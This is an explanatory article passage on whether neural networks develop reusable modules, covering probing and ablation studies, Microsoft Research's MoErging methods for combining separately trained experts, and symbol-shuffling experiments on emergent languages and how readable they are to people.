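An ordinary network that handles new combinations may have developed modules of its own. Redhardt and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Michael Lepori, Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick, who found that networks without built-in modules can develop modular subnetworks. In their own experiments, Redhardt and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify which modules a task used. The probe worked better on networks that generalised better. Networks that failed to generalise had lost this information in their deeper layers, even when the researchers had given them the list of modules directly.

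The pattern also appeared in four image generators, which had to draw scenes such as a panda with melons for eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt. The generators succeeded more often on the kinds of scene where a probe could recover the separate concepts from their activations. The correlation was weaker than in the synthetic tasks, and Redhardt and colleagues didn't test whether removing this information made the pictures worse.

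A network can also have modules without reusing them. It could have one module for "walk twice" and another for "look twice", and still fail on "jump twice". A single module for "twice" that works with any verb would be more useful. To find out which kind a network has, a researcher could ablate the module used for "twice" with one verb and check whether this also breaks "twice" with other verbs. Bushnaq and colleagues found something like a reusable module in a small language model, where ablating one component weakened attention to the preceding tokens in several heads at once.

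*Modularity and Compositionality* also raises the difficulty that people rarely specify what a network without modules would look like. Finding modules means little if no result could count against modularity. Comparing the network with a random one of the same size, as researchers recommend for sparse autoencoders, would be a reasonable start.

### Modules trained separately

Developers can train modules separately and combine them instead of waiting for them to form. Microsoft Research's *Toward modular models* (2024) describes a family of such methods called MoErging. Different groups each take an existing model and train it further on their own data to produce a set of experts. Someone then adds a router, whereas developers of an ordinary mixture-of-experts model train the router and experts together.

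Some routers are classifiers trained to recognise which expert a request belongs to. Others represent each expert's training data as vectors and select the expert whose vectors are closest to the request. Some methods don't train a router at all, and others learn a fixed mixture of experts for one task. Many of these methods need some access to the experts' training data, which rules them out for groups that can't share their data.

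If this works, a hospital could contribute an expert trained on its patient records without sharing the records, and developers could remove an expert trained on copyrighted text without retraining everything else. Combining experts might also help an assistant learn a task from few examples. To book flights on a particular website, for instance, it could combine one expert's skill at navigating websites with another's skill at making bookings.

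Microsoft Research presents these as possibilities that need substantial further research. The survey behind the post covers 29 methods, most of them less than a year old at the time, and their developers had rarely compared them with each other. The post mentions experiments in which storing knowledge in modules worked as well as looking up documents, or better. To test the claim about learners, experiments would instead need to compare combined experts with a single model trained on all the same data.

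When experts are trained separately, their developers know who trained each one and on what data, but an expert model for medicine may be as hard to interpret as any other model. Knowing what an expert was trained on is also of limited use for removing knowledge, because deleting the expert doesn't delete the same knowledge from the base model that all the experts started from.

### Can people read what helps a machine learn?

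Galke and colleagues' results suggest that people and machines benefit from the same structure. In highly structured languages, people and networks gave new scenes nearly identical labels, but in unstructured languages their labels diverged.

The languages that Chaabouni and colleagues' networks invented are a clear case where learning and readability come apart. The researchers examined one in detail, in which objects have two attributes with 100 values each and a message has three symbols. It worked on more than 99% of new objects. They shuffled some of the symbols between messages to see what the others contributed:

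| Symbols left in place | First attribute correct | Second attribute correct |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1% | 3% |
| Second only | 1% | 68% |
| Third only | 89% | 1% |
| Second and third | 89% | 69% |
| First and second | 1% | 100% |
| First and third | 100% | 3% |

The third symbol mostly gives the first attribute and the second symbol mostly gives the second attribute, so both are easy to describe. No short label would describe the first symbol. It gives the receiver almost no information by itself, and a researcher who looked at it alone would probably call it noise, but without it the receiver gets both attributes right only 61% of the time. The receiver uses it to resolve whatever the other two symbols leave ambiguous, much as a reader uses the words "steel beam" to tell which kind of crane a sentence is about.

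Chaabouni and colleagues chose this language because it was one of the easier ones to analyse. They had more trouble analysing others that worked just as well, and took this as a sign that compositional codes are easier for people to read.

A network can also have distinct, reusable parts that people can't identify. Redhardt and colleagues could find the modules with probes because they had built the tasks and knew what to look for. Researchers who study a language model don't have that knowledge, so even if the model learned by reusing parts, they would still have to find out what the parts are.
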